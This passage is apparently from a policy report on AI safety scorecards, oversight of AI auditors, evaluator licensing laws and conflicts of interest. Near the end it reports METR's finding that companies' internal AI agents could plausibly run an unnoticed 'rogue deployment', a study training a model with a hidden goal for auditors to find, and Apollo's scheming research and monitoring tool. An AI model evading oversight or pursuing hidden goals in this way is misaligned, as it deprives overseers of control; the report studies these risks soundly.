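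The Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower. Its 100 indicators measure what a company tells the public about how it built a model, what the model is like, and how people use it. A company gets credit for disclosing how much energy it used in training, whether the amount was large or small. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and the average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

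| Scorecard | What it measures | Who is behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices, incidents and public positions | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that lives on donations | Twice a year, latest in July 2026 |
| SaferAI's ratings | The content of published safety frameworks | SaferAI, a French nonprofit | Updated in July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Actions against extreme risks | Stein-Perlman, who launched it without funding | Unmaintained since September 2025 |
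| Foundation Model Transparency Index | How much companies disclose | Researchers at Stanford and other universities | Third edition in December 2025 |

A scorecard run by one unpaid person can easily stop being updated when that person moves on. The Future of Life Institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research, but the institute's staff now have to add newer papers themselves.

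### Missing information

Suppose company A scores 60 out of 100 on each of three indicators, while company B scores 80 on two of them and discloses nothing about the third. The grader's treatment of the missing score determines which company ranks higher.

| Treatment of the missing indicator | Company A | Company B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 60 | 53 | A |
| Estimate it at 70 | 60 | 77 | B |
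| Drop it for both companies | 60 | 80 | B |

B's true average is (80 + 80 + x)/3, where x is its real score on the third indicator. B is better than A if x is above 20, so counting B's silence as zero wrongly ranks it below A unless its undisclosed practice is very poor.

A score of zero does give B a reason to disclose, because disclosure can only raise its grade. With an estimate of 70, B gains by disclosing only if its real score is above 70, so a company with a poor practice does best by not disclosing it.

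A careful grader would allow for this. Suppose that companies' real scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that the grader starts by giving silent companies 50. Every company above 50 then discloses, and those still silent average 25. If the grader lowers the estimate to 25, companies above 25 disclose as well, and the rest average 12.5. The estimate keeps falling in this way. If disclosure had no downside for companies, it would end up close to zero, and the two methods would agree.

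In practice some companies have an innocent reason for silence, such as protecting a trade secret. Let s be the share of companies that would stay silent whatever their score. The silent group then contains these companies, which average 50, along with others that are hiding a score below the grader's estimate, g. The estimate is accurate when it equals the average of the whole group, which happens at

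g = 100 × √s / (1 + √s)

If a quarter of companies have an innocent reason for silence, g is 33 and B's average is 64, so B stays ahead of A. If only 4% do, g is 17 and B's average is 59, so A moves ahead. The right way to score silence can therefore differ between indicators on the same scorecard.

Security is probably the area where companies most often have a legitimate reason to stay silent, since a detailed account of their defences would help attackers. This was the problem with AI Lab Watch's low security rating for Google. Buck Shlegeris reported that the rating made the scorecard less credible to some people at Google DeepMind, who could compare it with what they knew. These employees are among the people best placed to improve the company's practices, so losing their trust considerably reduces a grader's influence. A rating based on a best guess of Google's actual security might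 have kept that trust, but it would have put less pressure on Google to disclose its practices.

The standard for security was also very demanding. In the last version of the site, Stein-Perlman asked whether companies were preparing to protect their models even from top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. Google DeepMind scored 5%, the highest of seven companies. A reader who saw only the 5% could easily have thought Google was more careless than its competitors.

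The Future of Life Institute has no indicator for how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. It looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This avoids giving any company an unfair zero for information it hasn't disclosed, but readers can't learn from the grade whether a thief could copy a model.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index can rightly give a company zero for information it doesn't disclose, because the index is meant to measure disclosure. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google explains that it withholds further details of its training data "for security reasons", and the researchers mark the item as not disclosed. That score is accurate as long as readers don't take it as a judgement of the data itself.

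The AI Safety Index has no fixed rule for missing information, so reviewers can treat it differently. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all got an F. Others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies. This is weak evidence in the companies' favour, since a company where employees are afraid to speak would also have no reports.

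Disclosure can also expose a weakness that other companies keep hidden. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing of a model related to its own internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute criticised this but still judged OpenAI best on risk assessment. Marking OpenAI below competitors that had not addressed the question would have encouraged every company to leave it unanswered next time.

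The five companies that answered the institute's survey have the five highest overall scores. Companies with good practices may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise a grade by giving reviewers something to credit. Readers can't tell from the grades alone which explanation is right, or whether both are. Z.ai, which answered, scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba, which did not, so even a small boost from answering could have decided their order.

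Graders could publish a best estimate with the range of scores that the missing information allows. For example, Company B would get 64 with a range of 53 to 87, and Company A would get 60 with no range. B could narrow its range at any time by disclosing more, and its employees could not complain that missing information had been wrongly scored as zero.

### Objections to the graders

The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. A company that lied convincingly in its documentation could therefore get a good grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

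But companies do not control everything that graders see. Reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms after reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexualised images of people, including minors. Surveys can also reveal facts that a company had no particular reason to publish. The institute asked companies about their ties to the outside evaluators who test their models. OpenAI listed METR and the British and American government institutes as having no financial ties to it, and left Apollo Research, SecureBio and the security firm Irregular off that list. Google DeepMind said that it pays its outside testers and has measures to keep the payments from depending on their conclusions. Readers of those testers' reports can use this information whatever they think of the grades, though checking whether the answers are true would require an audit.

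A large company can hire people to write an excellent policy that nobody follows. This is a serious problem for SaferAI, which judges frameworks as written. It is also a serious problem for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, where Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers on them. The AI Safety Index is less vulnerable to this problem. Its reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

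Written promises also have some value even when a company breaks them, because outsiders can point to the earlier text. Because the old versions were public, the reviewers could show that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic got the highest grade for its framework even though one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers seem to have given the framework's detailed definitions and thresholds more weight than the weaker promise.

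The Future of Life Institute lists the index on its website beside campaigns such as Protect What's Human. When an earlier edition came out, The American Bazaar reported a complaint by the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding standards. One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Two of the indicators also concern the institute's own activities. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a halt to developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

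These two indicators do not belong in the index, because a company can have excellent safety practices and still disagree with the institute about superintelligence. Their effect is probably small. If reviewers weighted indicators evenly, the two would make up about 3% of the overall score. Based on the published letter grades, even removing the whole information-sharing domain would leave the top four companies in the same order, and only Z.ai and Alibaba might change places.

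There is also little sign that donors influence the grades. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made the institute's largest gift in 2021. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, but his company xAI now has an F.

Agreement with other graders offers some reassurance, but less than it would if the graders were fully independent. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute pointed out that SaferAI's ratings, like its own, ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. But the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety-framework domain and draws on SaferAI's evidence, and the two share a view of good practice. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures different things and ranks the companies differently, with IBM far ahead and Anthropic and OpenAI in the middle, although xAI does badly in both this ranking and the institute's.

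University researchers can also have conflicts of interest. Kevin Klyman, who co-led the 2025 transparency index, took a job at Google that October. Wan and colleagues disclosed this, said they had finalised the scores before he moved, and had another team member review his contributions.

### Whether grades change what companies do

The best evidence comes from the second edition of the transparency index. In 2023 the researchers scored ten companies from public information and sent them the draft scores to rebut. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and every company scored in both years disclosed something new. The average score rose from 37 to 58. Some companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models.

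Because companies published this information in reports they wrote for the index, it is reasonable to credit the index with most of the change. But in 2025 only seven companies submitted reports, and the average score fell to 41. Part of the fall came from changes in the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had set stricter standards for several indicators, and they also scored some companies for the first time. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

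The AI Safety Index has had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the first time. Five companies also responded in 2026, though xAI, which had responded before, did not.

Answering a survey takes a company little effort, and it is harder to find a case where a grade changed an expensive decision. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives the results of the first index: a C for Anthropic and a D+ or lower for the other five companies, including an F for Meta. By 2026 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a C and Meta a D+. These grades were higher, but the institute had changed some of its indicators and reviewers in between. Companies also had other reasons to act.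 Five of them published or updated safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, and Meta's attitude to risk changed after it reorganised its leadership.

The weakened pause pledges are evidence against a strong effect of public grades on company behavior. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary safety system that has begun to erode before governments have created a durable replacement. The four companies that retreated hold the top four places in the index, so they had the most to lose from a bad grade, but that risk did not stop them. They might have retreated further without the index, but nobody can test that.

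Wan and colleagues suggest that grades have a more limited effect. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that they scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle of the transparency index. The researchers think large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, grades can lead a low-ranked company that cares about its reputation to improve, as may have happened with Meta, but have much less influence on the companies at the top, whose models are usually the most capable. xAI doesn't fit this explanation, since it stopped answering the survey and fell from fourth place to seventh.

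## Who sets the rules and checks the auditors

A public scorecard can give a developer a bad grade for poor safety practices, but an auditor who does poor work risks much less because nobody is responsible for checking it. Four tasks remain after evaluators have divided up the tests, audits and scorecards: writing standards, deciding who is qualified, re-checking a share of the audits, and penalizing auditors who do poor work.

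In an interview in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown of the auditing firm BABL AI says that clients can't tell which firms are able to do the work. Large companies mostly call one of a few well-known firms. Fathom is an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI.

| Task | US financial auditing | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing standards | A public board, with a regulator's approval | Evaluators, through a voluntary standard |
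| Deciding who is qualified | States license accountants, and the board registers firms | No one yet, though California has passed a scheme |
| Re-checking audits | The board inspects a selection every year | Critics and rival groups, as far as published evidence allows |
| Punishing bad audits | Fines, suspensions and bans | Damage to the auditor's reputation |

### AVERI and the AI Evaluator Forum

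The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, co-founded in 2025. It led the paper that proposed the four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute is not trying to be "the auditors exactly", though it plans a few pilot audits to show that the work is possible. It also builds tools, including BenchRisk, which rates the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could apply BenchRisk to a developer's confidential tests and vouch for them without publishing the questions.

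AVERI does not sell audits, so it can call for tougher rules without losing clients. Its funding leaves more room for conflicts of interest. Donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could gain if audits became routine, and employees below executive level at frontier AI companies, whose donations METR now refuses. No single donor supplies a majority of the funding. Five AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered AVERI free use of their models.

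The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations, including METR and AVERI. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages with a checklist that evaluators can attach to a report. In the checklist, evaluators state who they are, what they examined, what access they had, and what limits the developer placed on publication. Brundage, whose staff helped write the standard, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" for full audits.

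AEF-1 also has rules on independence, and these have drawn the most criticism. Bak-Coleman compared them with the conflict-of-interest rules that scientific journals and medical bodies use.

| Subject | Rule in AEF-1 | Gap | Rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances | A competitor of the developer may, if the evaluator discloses any shares it holds | Two American heart associations count ties to makers of competing products |
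| Employment | Evaluators say whether they currently work for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, finished consulting and pending job offers | The journal PNAS counts interests from the previous 48 months |
| Shares | People who own shares in the developer, or whose immediate family does, should stay out | More distant relatives, friends and colleagues | |
| Donors | No duty to disclose a donor's stakes in AI companies | A donor who profits when the developer does well | |

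The gaps have mattered in practice. METR answered "No" to the employment question in its autumn assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator had discussed a job with the company. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. OpenAI lists that researcher as a contributor to the model's system card. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI.

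None of this shows that anyone softened a finding, and METR disclosed the job talks voluntarily. But an evaluator with something to hide would have given the same truthful "No" and disclosed nothing more. The forum could fix most of this problem with little effort by asking about the past four years and pending offers.

It may find that hard, because its members would have to follow the stricter rule. Many evaluators come from AI companies, so a four-year rule with recusal would take some of the members' best staff off their most important projects. This is the main objection to letting evaluators regulate themselves. It applies less to the parts of AEF-1 that bind developers, such as disclosing limits on access, where evaluators and the public want much the same thing.

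### Why the United States created the PCAOB

American financial auditors used to regulate themselves too. The profession wrote its own auditing standards, and the large firms reviewed one another's work every three years. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte issued a clean report on Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

Later that year Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation with legal powers over the auditors of public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) cite the board's funding as a model for AI in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Public companies and brokers pay a compulsory fee, and the board can take legal action against those that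 don't. An audit firm therefore can't cut the board's funding by taking its business elsewhere.

The board annually inspects firms with more than 100 public clients, and inspects most others at least once every three years. It picks some audits because they look risky and others at random. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers on the hardest parts, question the team, and judge whether the evidence was enough to support the opinion, but they don't repeat the audit. The board then publishes a report on the firm without naming the clients. It keeps criticism of the firm's quality controls confidential for a year, then publishes it only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem.

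In 2024, inspectors found that financial auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% the year before. At the American arms of the four largest firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. These rates probably overstate the problem because inspectors look for risky audits, and a deficient audit doesn't mean the client's accounts were wrong. Even so, AI auditors lack the professional licences, settled standards and decades of practice that financial auditors have, so the first inspectors of AI audits should expect to find higher rates of deficient audits.

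Some evidence suggests that inspections help. Several countries long refused to let the board inspect their audit firms, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors open to inspection with those that were not, and found that the first group warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that allow inspections may differ in other ways, but this comparison is more informative than the board's own figures.

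Inspectors can leak confidential information to the firms they inspect. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board helped KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff revised some of the working papers. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. The board also depends on politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, though the provision never became law.

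### An AI version

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar nonprofit for AI. It would write baseline standards for a government to approve, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than a government department, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. To make capture harder, a large part of its board would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint and remove members.

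Kalkar and colleagues add that such a body should not conduct evaluations itself, since it would then be inspecting its competitors. They propose that it re-check a random sample of audits, those with the highest stakes, and any that attract credible complaints. It would accept each audit it checks, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. An auditor whose conclusion lacked support would redo the analysis at its own expense, and an auditor with serious or repeated failures could not take new work.

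Brundage and colleagues suggest checking an audit by having a second team repeat it with the same access, which is more demanding than the PCAOB's reading of working papers. If the two teams disagree, at least one has missed something or used poor judgement. But a repeat would take roughly as long as the original audit, and METR's assessment of one risk at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. More outsiders would also see the company's secrets, and staff who had already answered one team's questions would be better prepared for the second team.

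A cheaper version would give the second team the evidence file from the first audit and ask the team only to draw its own conclusion. This would catch poor judgement but not poor evidence-gathering. It would be well worth doing for METR's finding on Anthropic's early-warning threshold, because the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Brundage and colleagues also want someone to measure how often auditors agree when they see the same evidence. Simple agreement can be misleading here. Suppose two teams each judge the same 100 safety claims. They both accept 85, both reject 5, and split on the other 10, with each team rejecting five that the other accepts. They agree on 90% of the claims, which sounds excellent. But each team accepts 90 claims, so two teams that accepted claims at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic,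 corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.44 is mediocre. The claims that matter most are the 15 that at least one team rejected, and kappa is not higher because the teams agreed on only five of them.

The example uses claims rather than whole audits because, with about nine frontier developers, an inspector would need many years to collect 100 pairs of audits.

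High agreement among auditors doesn't prove that they are right. Kalkar and colleagues cite a concern that many evaluators share schools of thought and social circles with developers' staff, and two such teams could make the same mistake. They recommend that AI evaluation adopt a remedy from forensic science, which is to test examiners on cases where the organiser knows the answer, preferably without telling them which cases are tests.

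AI researchers have tried something close to it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could send the model requests but had no access to its inner workings or training data, failed. An accreditor could run this kind of test regularly without exposing any real company's secrets, but passing it would be weak evidence that an auditor can stand up to a client.

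### Stein and colleagues' three steps

A public body can also do some audits itself. Stein and colleagues used their nine industries to develop a method for deciding which ones. They treat designing an audit, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence as separate tasks, because different organisations can do each one. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

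The first step is to ask how critical the audit is, using the same four conditions that went with a larger government role in those industries. Highly critical audits need an independent auditor, meaning a public body or one that it appoints. The next step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them, which carries more weight when criticality is low. The last is to match an auditor to each part of the work. Here is how the method could apply to the bioweapons test that Thurnherr and colleagues considered and to a check on a company's own release rules:

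| | Bioweapons test | Governance check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon? | Did the responsible executive approve every release, as company policy requires? |
| Sensitivity | Very high, possibly classified | Moderate, mostly commercial |
| Cost of verification | High, with rare experts and deep access | Fairly low, from records and interviews |
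| Uncertainty about the risk | High | Low for this question |
| Harm to outsiders | Potentially catastrophic | Indirect |
| Who has the skills | A few government bodies and specialists | Many audit firms |
| Who designs it | A government institute with outside biologists | A public body and private auditors together |
| Who collects evidence | The institute, or specialists it appoints | A private auditor |
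| Who judges it | The institute | A private auditor, under public inspection |

This division is sensible, and it saves scarce government experts for work few others can do. Stein and colleagues similarly recommend that governments be directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. They recommend a private market under public oversight for most governance and security audits. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

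The governance check is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. A missing signature matters little by itself, but it could mean that a company released a dangerous model without review. An inspector should therefore be able to take over the case when a routine check reveals a serious problem.

The evidence behind the method is also thin. The researchers ranked industries with rough measures, using the number of Google News results to gauge public concern and the length of technical standards to gauge how well an industry understands its risks. They also assume that a regime works if its auditors suit the industry's conditions, but self-regulation looked like a reasonable fit for financial auditing until the Enron scandal.

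### The government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-equipped candidate for the bioweapons column. It is part of the government's science ministry, tests models before release by agreement with their developers, and studies how well safeguards withstand attack. Its Inspect software already serves as a technical standard of sorts, but the institute does not license other evaluators.

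CAISI is part of NIST, the American standards agency within the Department of Commerce. It too tests models by agreement, and it publishes evaluations of foreign models such as DeepSeek's. NIST has renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium, which has six task groups on measurement and evaluation and is recruiting members. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

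Both institutes belong to an international network with eight other members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it narrowed its work to the science of measurement. In July 2026 it issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators, NAAIMES (2026). The UK AI Security Institute has also publicised advice from partner institutes. Canada's institute, for example, recommends that evaluators state their aims and methods openly but withhold biological and chemical test data that could help an attacker.

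Joining a network doesn't enable every country to check an audit. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines who controls the design, computing power and model access in joint tests. Kenya got its access through an exercise on AI agents, and the public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. A country that has access only during an exercise can't repeat the test later. An international accreditor that several governments are supposed to trust would have to solve this problem first.

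### What the law requires

Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Few laws require them yet.

| Measure | Status | Duty concerning outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025, voluntary | Signatories have outsiders test their riskiest models, with exceptions |
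| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar disclosure |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | None; a voluntary pilot with up to five approved evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | None; the state approves evaluators that apply |
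| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year by evaluators that CAISI licenses |
| FRONTIER AI Act | In Congress since July 2026 | Assessments twice a year by evaluators that the Commerce Department licenses |

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk on a very large scale, but lets them do it themselves. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, also requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

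That exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but the definition of "qualified" matters because a company with demanding criteria could reject everyone. The code's criteria are expertise in the risk, technical skill, and good information security. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules, has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results. The office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

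California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside assessors, and to report before each major release how far those assessors were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act was amended to take much the same approach, and it also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither law requires audits, but both states can fine developers for false statements, which gives the public scorecards better evidence.

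Illinois requires frontier AI companies to hire auditors. Its law says the auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of those companies, but according to Kalkar and colleagues it names no authority to decide who qualifies. Someone will have to decide whether an auditor that depends on a developer's fees is financially independent of it. In California, SB 813 lets a state agency approve evaluators that show expertise, independence and documented methods, and a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, but developers don't have to hire one. Illinois could quickly settle who qualifies by accepting California's approvals.

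Where these laws don't apply, developers rely on promises such as those in the White House accord. Kalkar and colleagues think the accord endorses self-regulation and could diminish the value of the evaluators' work.

### Whether evaluators should need a licence

Both federal proposals in the table would license evaluators, which US legislators call independent verification organisations. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would not require licences. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill in Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which Kalkar and colleagues describe as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Anthropic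 said it would rewrite a separate passage that would override some state laws.

Licensing auditors would stop a developer from meeting an audit requirement with whichever firm it expected to be most lenient. This is a strong argument for licensing where audits are compulsory and the developer chooses the auditor. Without licensing, the law would create demand for cheap, lenient audits, much as the court order in Gujarat did. But certification didn't prevent bad audits there, so licensing helps only if someone re-checks the auditors' work.

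Opponents of licensing can point out that nobody yet knows how to test for a good AI auditor. A licence based on today's methods could favour large firms with compliance departments and shut out small research groups, which find many of the problems. It would also give the government of the day power over who may examine AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues take these problems seriously and suggest that the licensing body may need protection from political change. They also suggest that licences should start with what an examiner can verify now, such as relevant expertise and written procedures, and add approved methods later. Each licence would cover a type of work, so a group licensed to test AI tutors could not automatically assess cyberattacks.

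The shortage of evaluators is a weaker objection than it seems. Suppose a federal law required two audits a year at each of five developers, and each audit examined four risks as thoroughly as METR examined one at Anthropic. The audits would take 1,120 person-weeks a year, or about 25 people working full time. Re-checking a fifth of them would take about five more people. Brundage and colleagues count a few hundred specialists worldwide, so audits this modest are feasible, though higher assurance levels would need far more people.

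The other dispute is over liability. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Small auditors need some protection, because one lawsuit from a developer could ruin them and the fear of it might keep them away from the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow good practice, and they warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. The federal draft is broader because it would also protect careless auditors. Victims could still sue an auditor who deliberately hid a fault, but they would struggle to prove it was deliberate. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Connecticut's pilot is worth watching for that reason,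 since a company that passes can use the result as evidence in its defence in civil cases.

Taking away a licence is the harshest penalty in most of these schemes, and it may be the hardest to use. Andersen's collapse left four giant accounting firms. When prosecutors declined in 2005 to indict KPMG over illegal tax shelters, many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of reducing the number to three. If only two or three groups can audit a frontier developer, a regulator will be just as reluctant to close one. Smaller penalties, such as paying for a repeat audit or barring the person who led the work, would be easier to impose, so auditors would be more likely to believe the regulator would use them.

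## Whether to separate the jobs or combine them

Inspectors and licensing bodies can catch bad audits only after auditors have written them. Lawmakers could prevent some bad audits by restricting which jobs one organisation may do, but that would also split up a small group of experts. How much a split would help depends on which jobs it separates.

### Building tests and auditing

An auditor that built its own test knows which failures are spurious and how to get a model's best performance. During audits it also learns which tests are missing. In spring 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main finding: the AI agents these companies use internally could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate by themselves and nobody knows about it, and they plausibly had a reason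 to try. In October METR proposed a way to assess whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm. The spring exercise may not have led to the proposal, but a group that had only tested public models would hardly have known which internal records to ask for.

METR's role has changed a great deal since 2024, when it called itself a developer of methods for others to use. The four companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had previously had. METR thanked the companies' staff for working on "a process with no established template", and it wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments of this kind. It also says it evaluates models partly to pilot third-party evaluator arrangements, so its audits are partly research into how audits should work.

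The drawback is that METR judges companies using methods it has a reason to defend. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 20% of the time. If a second team uses an equally good test with unrelated flaws, the chance that both miss the danger is 4%. That chance rises to about 11% if half of each test's misses come from a shared flaw, and to 20% if the second team just reruns the original test and gets the same answers. A second opinion therefore protects an auditor that relies on its own test only if it comes from a different test.

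METR has a similar conflict over rules. In November 2025, it reported that it was still helping AI companies develop their safety policies. When METR judged in November 2026 whether Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold, it applied a rule that addressed criticism METR had made in February. This probably made METR a better-informed reviewer, but another group should judge whether the threshold is in the right place.

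Disclosure does little about either conflict, because people already know who invented the time horizon. The two American heart associations that Bak-Coleman cites let guideline panel members with a conflict join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations their conflict affects, which would help more. An evaluation group could likewise let the people who built a test explain it, while others decide how much weight the result deserves. The people deciding should include outsiders, since colleagues may be reluctant to say that their organisation's best-known measurement is misleading.

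METR also publishes enough of its data for critics such as Fithian to reanalyse it. With both safeguards, combining research and audits seems worth the risk for now.

### Auditing and grading companies

Readers would learn a lot if auditors graded companies. An embedded evaluator might have known, for example, whether Google's security deserved the low rating AI Lab Watch gave it.

But as Buck Shlegeris points out, a company has less reason to be open with an evaluator who will rank it against its competitors. Even letter grades could help an attacker, because if an auditor examined two companies' defences and gave one an A for security and the other a D, the attacker would know which to try first.

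The grades would also rest on very unequal evidence. METR has close access at Anthropic, a narrower role at OpenAI, and no announced role at most of the other companies in the AI Safety Index. A careful grader could publish a wider range for the companies it knew less about, but companies that had given it access might reasonably feel penalized for their openness.

An internal barrier can't solve this problem. Keeping the audit files from the graders removes the reason to combine the two jobs, because their grades will be no better than a separate publisher's. If the graders do see the files, companies will hold back information.

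Separate organisations can get most of the benefit of combining the jobs if auditors publish their conclusions in a common format and graders use them. The grader can then be harsh without anyone's permission. For instance, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse its retreat on pause commitments and put stronger safeguards on military use of its systems. An embedded evaluator might share those views, but its agreement with the company probably wouldn't cover those subjects.

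### Building tests and publishing scores

Combining research with a public scorecard causes the least trouble. A group that runs its own test on every new model quickly notices broken questions and knows when the test has become too easy. Epoch AI and Stanford's HELM project both work this way.

A publisher may favour its own tests over better ones, or let a funder see the answers, as happened with FrontierMath. Disclosure works well against these problems because a rival can rerun the test and publish a different ranking if the tasks and settings are public. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Disclosure offers less protection when questions are private, so a publisher that uses private questions should let at least one outside group inspect them.

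Groups that announce test results also have a reason to prefer dramatic ones. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that alarming findings about what a model can do attract the press and also suit developers, because a dangerous model sounds powerful. A model that misbehaves in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in 50%. A separate publisher would not fix this, because it would want attention too. Printing how often the model misbehaved next to the claim would help more.

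### Apollo's research, assessments and product

Apollo Research combines auditing with selling a monitoring tool. It studies scheming, advises governments, and has six people working inside OpenAI. Its tool, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents and works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that Watcher catches 93% of high-severity failures, wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions, and adds 3 to 5% to the cost of running an agent.

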